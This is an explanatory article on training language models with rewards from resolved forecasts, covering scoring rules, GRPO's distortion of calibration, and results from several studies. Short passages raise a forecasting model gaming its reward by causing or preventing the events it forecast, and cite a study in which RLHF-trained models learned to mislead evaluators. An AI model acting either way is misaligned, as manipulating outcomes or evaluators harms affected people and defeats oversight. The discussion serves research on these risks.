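# Resolved forecasts as a training signal for AI judgment, and the risk of manipulated outcomes

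## How a resolved forecast becomes a training reward

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of real events, such as an election result or the end of a war, when there is too little data to rely on statistics alone and the forecaster has to read, weigh evidence and reason. Researchers now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They ask a model for a probability, score it against what happened, and adjust the model to make forecasts like the better-scoring ones more likely. A forecast is resolved once the outcome is known, and its score is the training signal.

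Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes one such project by the forecasting company Mantic and suggests that cheap automated forecasts could improve decisions across business and government. One worry is that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could in principle earn that reward by bringing about the events it forecast.

### One question from start to finish

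In June 2026, traders on Polymarket could bet on the question "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?" Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so a contract's price serves as the crowd's probability of that event. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 2,400 resolved Polymarket questions to train and test a forecasting model, and published the model's full working on the Iran question.

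A question first needs resolution criteria, the rules that fix in advance what counts as yes. ClearMarket, a website that reproduces the rules of prediction markets, lists the criteria for this question. It would resolve yes only if Trump was physically present, negotiating for the United States with representatives of Iran, by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 June. The criteria are this specific because "diplomatic meeting" could otherwise cover a phone call or talks through a go-between. Criteria for military questions are even longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reproduces a market on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break, in which a missile counted only if it landed, and interceptions, artillery fire and cyberattacks did not count. A question's resolution is the ruling made under its criteria.

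The answer to the Iran question was already known when the model received it, so the researchers had the model forecast as if from an earlier date, a practice called backtesting. They set the cutoff at 11 June, 19 days before the deadline, and ran every search result through filters meant to remove anything published later. They also chose only questions with cutoffs after the release of the underlying model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so that it could not have learned the answers in its original training.

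The model's first estimate was 15%, based on Trump's withdrawal from the earlier nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Its searches then returned outdated material, the filters blocked two pages, and its estimate fell to 8%. Another search found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 reporting that a new agreement was under negotiation, and the estimate rose to 75%. After reading a summary of the article, the model submitted 20%, because the talks ran through intermediaries in Pakistan and the criteria required Trump to be present. The question resolved no.

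That record comes from a test of the finished model, so the score didn't change the model. In training, the model made eight attempts at each question, which were scored the same way. After every batch of 64 questions, the training software used the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe that others can run, does not let the model search. The prompt contains the event, some dated reference material, the resolution criteria and the closing time, and the model answers with a single number between 0 and 1. One question is whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain in July 2025, with summaries of articles about both clubs attached.

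A model can also be trained on events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects an average of about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and gives probabilities for events due the next day. At 8:30 the following evening, the software looks up the outcomes, assigns a reward to each stored attempt and updates the model. The software does not score questions that have no published answer. Because nobody knows the answers when the model forecasts, the method does not need to filter out later information, but the model can learn only as fast as outcomes become available.

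### Scoring a probability

The most common score in this work is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

If a forecaster states 80% and the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better. The model's 20% on the Iran meeting also scored 0.04, because the meeting did not happen and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 stated 35% on the same question and scored 0.12. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Training software maximizes rewards, so Afifi and colleagues used 1 − (p − y)², which makes higher scores better and gives 0.96 for the model's Iran forecast. To discourage attempts that ended without a forecast, they gave them a reward of 0.55, well under the 0.75 for answering 50%.

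The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22. The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a log score of −4.6. For such mistakes, the log score falls without limit as the stated probability nears 100%. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train on the log score in *Future-as-Label*, so they keep every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%. Mantic tried both scores and found training steadier with the Brier score, perhaps because its bounded range makes updates less erratic. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually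 holds.

A single score reveals little about a forecaster, since a forecast of 20% is compatible with either outcome. Over many questions, researchers can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that about 30% of the events a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will not happen. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten groups by stated probability, then averaging the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups.

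A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, however. Stating the base rate, which is the share of comparable questions that resolve yes, for every question gives good calibration but doesn't show which events are more likely than others. In one of the tournaments that Mantic used, 18.8% of the questions resolved yes. On a set of questions with that share, always answering 18.8% gives an average Brier score of 0.15, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The advantage is smaller when the base rate is closer to 50%. On the test questions in the Thinking Machines recipe, where a perfect reward is 1, always answering 50% gives a reward of 0.750, and always answering the base rate of the training questions gives 0.771. The model scored 0.800 before any training on forecasts. Claims of forecasting skill should therefore be measured against baselines like these.

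### From a score to a better forecast

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each of its answers a score, called a reward, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model samples its text one fragment at a time, so the same question can produce different reasoning and different answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which training moves the weights in the direction that would make each answer more likely, by an amount proportional to that answer's reward. This suits forecasting because nobody has to supply a model answer or grade the reasoning, and no one can write out the correct reasoning for an event that has not happened.

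The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model answers the same question several times. The software scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score, then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Levy gives the example of a model that produces 31 wrong solutions and one right one to a hard problem. Training strongly reinforces the right solution, and similar reasoning becomes more common. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, but several forecasting teams drop this step because it encourages overconfidence.

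Forecasts in a group usually differ in how close their probabilities are to what happened, rather than in whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a model had made four attempts at the Iran question. The table shows the reward each attempt would have received under 1 − (p − y)², and how far that reward would have been above or below the group's average.

| Stated probability | Reward if no meeting | Against the average | Reward if meeting | Against the average |
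|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | +0.12 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 0.96 | +0.09 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| 35% | 0.88 | +0.01 | 0.58 | +0.09 |
| 60% | 0.64 | −0.23 | 0.84 | +0.35 |

Whichever way the question resolves, the forecast closest to the outcome gets the strongest push, even if 20% was the most sensible number. Levy makes the same point with a die. The right probability of rolling a six is one in six, yet when a six comes up, a single training step gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100%. Training on many questions corrects this. If meetings like this one happen one time in five, the pushes in the table average +0.04 for the 10% forecast, +0.05 for 20%, +0.03 for 35% and −0.11 for 60% over many such questions. The 20% forecast gets the highest average, but its advantage is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question.

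A single score at the end determines the update to the whole attempt, including every search and every sentence of reasoning. On the Iran question, the model's forecast was 8% before it found an article reporting that negotiations were under way. Had it stopped there, it would have scored 0.006, which is better than the 0.04 it received, so an outcome reward would have favoured not finding the article. Xu and colleagues describe such rewards as sparse and noisy, and say they do little to identify which intermediate steps helped. They also warn that some training set-ups may push models towards simply stating base rates.

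### Why researchers want outcomes as a reward

Reinforcement learning made its largest early gains with language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. Most of what people call judgment can't be checked this way. For example, no automated test can grade advice on a merger or an assessment of another government's intentions when it is given.

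Forecasts fall between the two, in what Levy calls "a gray zone of verifiability", because no answer exists when the model makes its forecast, but one will arrive. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied the training methods used for mathematics and code to 10,000 Polymarket questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. They found that a fairly small model could learn from outcomes despite the noise. In their later work, *Future-as-Label*, they write that "Time creates free supervision." News archives supply both the questions and, a few weeks later, the answers, so the training material grows daily without human graders.

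Scoring a forecast requires a judgment about what happened. *Future-as-Label* uses a separate language model to read later news and resolve each question, and discards the questions that the model cannot resolve with high confidence. This model can make mistakes, but it never sees the forecasts, and it has information that the forecaster lacked. In the common practice of having one model grade another's answer, the grader sees the same material as the model it grades and may miss the same things.

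The main alternative for open-ended questions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Because these ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent" (*Deep Learning for Physicists*), developers train a second model to predict them and use its scores as the reward. The weakness of this method is that the answer people prefer may not be the correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect approval signal, for question answering and programming tasks, learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the number of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased far less than it had under approval training.

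This result is encouraging for forecasting, because a persuasive argument can't change whether Trump met the Iranians. In the same experiment, though, models rewarded only for the right answer on the question-answering task gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. A forecasting reward likewise depends only on the number and not on the argument for it, which matters if a person has to decide whether to act on the forecast.

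### From forecasting to strategy

Strategic judgment means choosing well among uncertain courses of action when feedback is slow and other people react. Forecasting is part of it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) defines strategic foresight as accurate judgment about uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they unfold, and a Brier score measures something close to that. But a strategist also has to choose what to do. The essay *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, about why so few organizations use forecasts, distinguishes asking "will Y happen?" from asking "should we do X?"

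An American official deciding in June 2026 whether the president should join the talks needed two conditional forecasts: the chance of an agreement if the president went, and the chance if the president stayed home. Knowing that a meeting had a 20% chance would have helped little. Only one of the two conditional forecasts would resolve. So the first question about this form of training is whether rewards from resolved forecasts teach a model to choose well, or only to assign accurate probabilities on questions like those it trained on.

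The second question is whether training on forecast scores would lead a capable agent to interfere with outcomes if it had the means. *Future-as-Label* assumes that events resolve independently of the model. That holds in backtesting because the past is fixed, but a live forecast is made a day or a month before the event resolves, so the model might be able to affect the result. Xu and colleagues list the feedback from deployed forecasts to outcomes among the field's unsolved problems. A model that honestly put the Iran meeting at 20% could expect an average reward of 0.84. If it could prevent the meeting, it could forecast 0% and receive the full reward of 1.

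## When scoring rules reward honest probabilities, in theory and in training

Under the Brier and log scores, a model that can't influence the Iran talks earns the highest average reward by stating the probability that its evidence supports. Researchers therefore expect training on outcomes to produce honest forecasts rather than timid or exaggerated ones. But the mathematical result concerns expected scores, while training software works with small groups of sampled forecasts, all scored against one outcome. The original version of GRPO also rescales the scores in a way that rewards exaggeration.

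### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening and is deciding what probability p to report. If the event happens, the Brier score will be (1 − p)², and if it doesn't, the score will be p². The expected score is therefore

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

Lower is better. Reporting 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Hedging at 50% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. To see that nothing beats 70%, write q for the belief and multiply out:

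q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the event is, and no report can change it. The term (p − q)² is the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero only when they are equal. Only an honest report therefore achieves the best expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the forecaster with a 70% belief would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report of 70% but only 0.30 for a report of 100%. A model trained on this score would learn to round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

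The Brier and log scores belong to a large family of proper scoring rules. Leonard Savage described how to construct such rules in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery generalized the result in 2007. The construction starts from the expected score of an honest forecaster, written G(q) for an event with probability q. With the negative Brier score, where higher is better, G(q) = −q(1 − q). This equals −0.25 when q is 0.5 and rises to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. Its graph is U-shaped, and a function that bends upward like this is called convex.

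Now fix one report, say 70%, and let the true probability vary. The forecaster's expected score is a weighted average of two numbers, the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't, so its graph is a straight line. The line touches the curve where the true probability is 70% and lies below it everywhere else. Anyone who reports 70% when the truth is different can therefore expect less than an honest forecaster would get. Any convex function produces a proper rule in this way, through the formula

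S(p, y) = G(p) + G′(p)(y − p)

where G′ is the slope of the curve. Conversely, every proper rule comes from some convex function, and the rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. Putting in G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives back −(p − y)². The log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that searches a news archive before forecasting. The paper proves that the model's expected shortfall against the best possible forecast splits into an information gap, caused by evidence the model failed to find, and a reporting gap, caused by misreporting the evidence it did find. Suppose the articles a model found support 35%, but it reports 60%. Suppose also that the complete archive would support 20% in half of such cases and 50% in the other half. The information gap then worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, and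 the reporting gap worsens it by 0.0625. The reward therefore favours both better searching and better reporting, but it does not show which of the two improved.

### What the guarantee assumes

Properness assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score. A tournament that pays only the winner violates this assumption, because a bold forecast can improve the chance of finishing first even when it lowers the expected score. Properness also assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, which would be false of a model able to prevent the Iran meeting.

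The log score has no lower limit, so programmers usually impose one, which can remove the incentive to report very small probabilities honestly. In one set of experiments, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% on the actual outcome as if it were 0.1%. For an event with a real chance of 0.05%, reporting zero then scores slightly better than reporting 0.05% if the event doesn't happen, and the same if it does. Keeping the whole forecast between 0.1% and 99.9% removes the advantage of reporting zero, but zero still scores the same as an honest 0.05%. Neither method rewards a model for distinguishing a 0.05% risk from an impossibility. This hardly affects an average score over ordinary news questions, but it would matter for forecasts of rare disasters.

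### How dividing by the spread distorts the target

GRPO's first adjustment, subtracting the group's average reward, is harmless. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that with G answers in a group, the subtraction multiplies the expected update for each forecast by (G − 1)/G, which makes the updates slightly smaller but doesn't change their direction.

The original GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread, and that spread depends on what happened. For the four forecasts of the Iran meeting, 10%, 20%, 35% and 60%, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 if there is no meeting and 0.24 if there is one. Dividing therefore enlarges the pushes from "no" outcomes more than the pushes from "yes" outcomes. If such meetings take place one time in five, the forecasts are pushed as though meetings were rarer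 than that.

| Stated probability | Average push without dividing | Average push after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.04 | +0.47 |
| 20% | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| 35% | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| 60% | −0.11 | −1.04 |

Before the division, the correct forecast of 20% gets the strongest encouragement. Afterwards, 10% does.

Ye and colleagues derive the probability that the divided rewards favour. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the model's scores when k happens. In a large group, the software divides every push by about σ(k) whenever k occurs, and k occurs with probability q(k). On average, then, outcome k influences training in proportion to q(k)/σ(k). The undivided score would have the same effect if the outcomes really had those proportions as their probabilities. Since the score is proper, the best report is no longer q but a tilted target:

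target(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] ÷ [sum of q(j)/σ(j) over all outcomes j]

Suppose the true probability is 20% and the model's reports, p, cluster tightly around it with standard deviation s. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Near p = 20%, the first changes 1.6 times as fast as p and the second 0.4 times as fast, so the scores have standard deviations of about 1.6s and 0.4s. Dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of its scores gives "yes" a weight of 0.2/(1.6s) = 0.125/s and "no" a weight of 0.8/(0.4s) = 2/s. The s cancels, so the target is 0.125/2.125, or about 6%.

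Switching to another proper rule doesn't help. Savage's formula implies that for any smooth proper rule, the two spreads in a tight cluster have the ratio (1 − p) to p. The odds of the target are therefore the true odds multiplied by the odds at which the reports cluster. If the true probability and the reports are both 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the target has odds of 1 to 16, which is the 6% above. Once the reports have moved to 6%, the target has odds of 1 to 64, or 1.5%. In this way, reports drift towards 0% for an event with a true chance below one half and towards 100% for an event with a chance above one half.

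This calculation assumes a large group of forecasts made from the same evidence, and it gives the direction of the next update, not the result of a whole training run. The distortion also depends on how the model's reports are currently distributed. When they are spread evenly across the whole range, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no distortion. For questions with several possible answers, Ye and colleagues show that the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it, or move probability between answers.

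The division remained in use for so long because GRPO was built for mathematics, where each problem always has the same right answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Forecasting rewards are inherently noisy, and they cluster more tightly as training makes a model's answers more consistent.

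### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 generated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a known true rate of "yes". They trained a toy model to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as the reward. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% in every category with a true rate below one half and to 99% in every category above it, as the odds calculation predicts. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without the division by the spread. Two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the spread did about as well as the modified GRPO.

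They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on laboratory results. The model had to forecast whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly change a given pattern of activity in human cells. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The two versions put almost the same share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% (67% and 68%), so measuring only accuracy would have missed the difference. The comparison overstates what a careful developer would lose, because the standard GRPO model's validation score began to fall early in training and the researchers deliberately let it continue to see where it would end up.

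In these experiments the reward was always the log score. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec only calculated the bias in the updates, which followed the same pattern. Ye and colleagues have since trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with both scores on Polymarket events that often had more than two possible answers. Within each pair of runs, they changed only the score. The Brier score in the table adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2.

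| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 in the study's main evaluation on the same questions, and spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers scored 0.771. Training with the division thus seems to have been worse than no training.

Part of the gap in the Brier row comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, against 3 for the other model. But in the log-score runs, unusable answers were equally rare with and without the division, and the gap was just as wide. When Ye and colleagues compared only the questions that both models in a pair had answered properly, removing the division still gave significantly better scores. The share of questions on which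 the answer the model rated most likely was correct did not differ significantly. The division did almost all of its harm by making the probabilities too extreme.

A developer who tracks only the percentage of correct answers would miss the fault, but anyone who used the probabilities to decide how much to stake on a forecast would be badly misled. Deleting one step from the training software fixes the fault.

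### Five proper rules compared

Without the division, any strictly proper rule should in theory lead to the same forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds in practice. The team included Philip Tetlock, known for his research on human forecasting tournaments, and the statistician Ville Satopää. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 resolved news questions, changing only the scoring rule, and tested each version on 965 others. To keep the rewards faithful to each rule, they removed both the division and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which trades forecasting accuracy against similarity to the old answers.

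Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family. The beta rules are easiest to understand by considering many people who each act on a forecast if it exceeds a personal threshold. Someone with a threshold of 30% loses 0.7 by failing to act before an event that happens and 0.3 by acting before one that doesn't. Adding up the losses over all thresholds, weighted equally, gives half the Brier score. The beta rules weight the thresholds unequally. Beta(8,8) puts most of the weight on thresholds near 50%, and Beta(2,8) on low ones.

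The ranking measure in the table is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
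| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training with each rule improved the original model's Brier score by a statistically significant margin. Since 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, always answering with that base rate would have scored 0.204. The original model was already 0.018 better than that, and training with the Brier score more than doubled this margin. But much of the improvement came from correcting the original model's probabilities, which were generally too high. The trained models gave low probabilities far more often. When the improvement is statistically divided into bias, information and noise, reduced bias accounts for more of it than better information does under every rule, though the two are nearly equal for Beta(8,8).

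Beta(8,8) did worst, and its calibration error was barely better than the original model's. Like the other rules, it is proper, so an honest report earns the highest expected reward, but that doesn't guarantee that the reward falls noticeably when the report is wrong. Beta(8,8) puts less than a thousandth as much weight on a threshold of 10% as on 50%, so a model loses almost no expected reward by reporting 15% when the true probability is 5%. Most of the training questions resolved no, and many of the forecasts that needed correcting probably lay in that low range. The developer's choice of rule therefore also determines which errors the model will learn to correct first.

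The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the researchers ran most of the rules only once. When they repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the order reversed. The log-trained models averaged a Brier score of 0.165 and the Brier-trained models 0.166, with overlapping ranges, and the ranking measure was identical. The log-trained models still had a lower average calibration error, at 0.043 against 0.066, though the worst log run was no better calibrated than the best Brier run. Log and Brier therefore seem about equally good for accuracy, and log may give slightly better calibration, at least for this model and these questions.

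### Whether one outcome is enough

Even an undistorted score is noisy. If events happen one time in five, an honest forecast of 20% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25% by 0.0025. On a single question, though, the honest forecast gains 0.0225 if the event fails to happen and loses 0.0775 if it does. If the questions are independent, its average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,000 of them. For a forecast that differs from the true probability q by d, the number is roughly 16q(1 − q)/d², so a forecast of 60% for the same events would take only about 16 questions to distinguish from the honest one. Outcomes can therefore correct large errors with far less data than small ones.

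Levy tested how much this noise harms training by turning school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 into forecasting questions. In one version, a small model's reward depended on how close it came to the right answer. In another, the software treated the right answer as a percentage probability, tossed a coin with those odds, and scored the model against 0 or 100 depending on the result. In a third, the model was rewarded only for writing its answer in the correct format. After training, the model solved 75% of problems when scored against the right answers and about 67.5% when rewarded only for format. With the coin tosses it averaged 65%, and most runs did worse than the format-only reward, which gave the model no information about the right answers.

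In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that these experiments had kept GRPO's division by the spread, and says that this weakens their results. If a model correctly works out 70 and clusters its answers there, the odds calculation suggests that the division pushes it towards 84, which the test then marks wrong. Some of the harm that looks like the effect of noise may therefore have come from this distortion. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions in the same thesis, they settled on answering 50% to everything. The division doesn't explain this failure as readily, because it tends to push forecasts to the extremes. Levy attributes the failure to the noise of single outcomes at this scale of training.

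Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) found the same weakness in American football, where data is plentiful. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, they trained language models to estimate, during a game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. When they scored each estimate against the final result, training made calibration worse. They identify two causes. A single result is one draw from the probability that the model should learn, so the reward pulls the forecast towards whichever side happened to win. And because the update also adjusts the reasoning that comes before the forecast, training made that reasoning incoherent. If the software also divided rewards by their spread, that could be a third cause.

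Singh and colleagues replaced the final result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. This removes most of the luck from the reward and still relies only on recorded outcomes. They also kept the updates from changing the model's reasoning, either by having it answer without reasoning or by excluding the reasoning text from the update. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the betting market's calibration when it answered directly, and it was better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. However, the frontier model had an equally good Brier score, and so did a simple table of past win rates, which the trained model had essentially learned. The betting market kept a small lead, which Singh and colleagues attributed to live information about the game that the models didn't have.

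Other teams have trained models successfully on single outcomes. The 2025 Polymarket study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, did so with a 14-billion-parameter model, and Turtel and colleagues did so in *Future-as-Label*. The five-rule comparison and the AlphaBet system also rely on realized outcomes. The question is why training on single outcomes worked in these studies but failed in others.

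The division by the spread is the best-supported explanation, because Ye and colleagues isolated its effect in a controlled comparison. Levy used it, but the 2025 Polymarket study, the five-rule comparison and the main AlphaBet runs did not. Model size is a less well-supported explanation. The models that learned from outcomes were mostly much larger than Levy's, but one model Levy tried on resolved questions had 14 billion parameters, the same number as the model that succeeded in the Polymarket study.

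The independence of the outcomes probably matters too. Every play in a football game shares one final result, so a hundred plays from one game provide only one independent outcome. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses simulations to show how hard it is to fit even conventional statistical models to data this noisy and correlated. News questions overlap much less. AlphaBet reused each event only about four times on average, at different dates before the outcome.

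The studies also required different degrees of precision. The news-trained models began with large, consistent errors, which a few thousand outcomes are enough to correct. Singh and colleagues measured their models against a betting market, and closing the last few percentage points of that gap takes far more outcomes. This can explain why progress would be slow in football, but not why calibration got worse, so the damage to the reasoning still needs attention.

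That damage may be more common than the scores show. *OpenForecaster*, a project that trains models on open-ended questions, avoids relying on yes-or-no questions partly because a model can reason badly and still guess correctly, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome may encourage explanations that fit what happened instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. Bereket and Leskovec say that their well-calibrated models did not necessarily reason rigorously about uncertainty. In the five-rule comparison, changing only the scoring rule moved the average answer length from 363 tokens to 2,692, although every rule scored only the final number.

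The football solution is hard to apply to strategic questions. Teams have faced third down with a three-point lead many times, so a table of past results exists, but few presidents have considered joining indirect talks with Iran through Pakistan. Grouping that question with other diplomatic meetings would give a steadier reward, but it would teach the model the group's average and penalize forecasts that reflect what makes the case unusual. Using a market price removes the need for similar past cases but carries over the market's mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a developer who switches from outcomes to prices accepts more bias in return for less variance.

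## What models have learned from training on resolved questions

Since 2025, researchers have published six substantial efforts to train a model on resolved questions and test it on others, and scores improved in all six. A model's score can improve because it finds better evidence, reads evidence better, or just stops overstating its probabilities. Where researchers have separated these effects, the largest share of the gain came from correcting probabilities and the smallest from finding better evidence.

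### Training on evidence that someone else collected

In four of the six efforts, the model forecast from headlines, articles or summaries that the researchers had put in its prompt, and it didn't search during training.

In their 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in text before answering. For each of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second round, they added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. The reward was the negative Brier score. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. They included whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February and whether Southampton would win a football match.

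| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model narrowly beat o1, a frontier model of the time that was probably at least ten times larger. A second version, trained with a modified GRPO, scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant, so it is fair to call the trained models about level with o1. Training closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Training on the 10,000 market questions alone brought the score to 0.199. The last 0.009 of improvement came from adding the generated questions and combining seven answers at the same time, so the study doesn't show how much the generated questions helped.

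Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share on every test question. The trained model made $52 on stakes of $433, while o1 made $39. Almost all the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model therefore seems to have had some information that was not reflected in the prices, even though the prices were more accurate overall. But the untrained model also made a profit, and some of the return may come from the simulation's assumption that a trader could always deal within one cent of the last quoted price.

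Without safeguards, training on outcome rewards had the side effect of making some of the model's answers switch between English and Chinese or break off mid-word. The team added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Most of the same team, at the forecasting company Lightning Rod Labs, published *Future-as-Label* in January 2026. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news, with the log score as the reward. On a test set of 293 questions written by people on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, the Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger, had a Brier score of 0.211 on the same questions. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained 32B model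 gave 0.239, so averaging doesn't explain the result. On a second test set, of 500 generated questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198. The untrained 32B model was a very weak starting point, however, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

### Rewards for questions without fixed answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster on 52,183 questions that, unlike yes-or-no questions, don't supply the possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model names an answer and states the probability q that it is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², so an answer with a stated probability of 0% scores zero whether it is right or wrong.

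They compared three rewards. The first gave one point for a correct answer and ignored the stated probability, so it did not discourage overconfidence. The resulting model's Brier-type score was negative, worse than it would have scored by stating 0% every time. The second reward was the Brier-type score alone. It improved accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time.

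The arithmetic explains why. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model honestly states q = c, its expected reward is

c[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − c)c² = c²

For an unlikely outcome, c² is tiny. The third reward added the accuracy point to the Brier-type score, which raised the expected reward to c + c².

| Chance that the best guess is right | Expected reward, Brier alone | Expected reward, accuracy plus Brier |
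|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.44 |

"Unknown" at 0% earns nothing in either column. Under the Brier reward alone, a model gains almost nothing by offering a guess with a 10% chance of being correct, so training has few correct low-probability guesses to reinforce. With the accuracy point added, a correct guess stated at 10% earns 1.19 instead of 0.19. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability q, so a model still earns the highest expected reward by stating its probability honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose above its level under the Brier reward alone. This matters for strategy, where the useful answer is often a possibility that nobody has listed.

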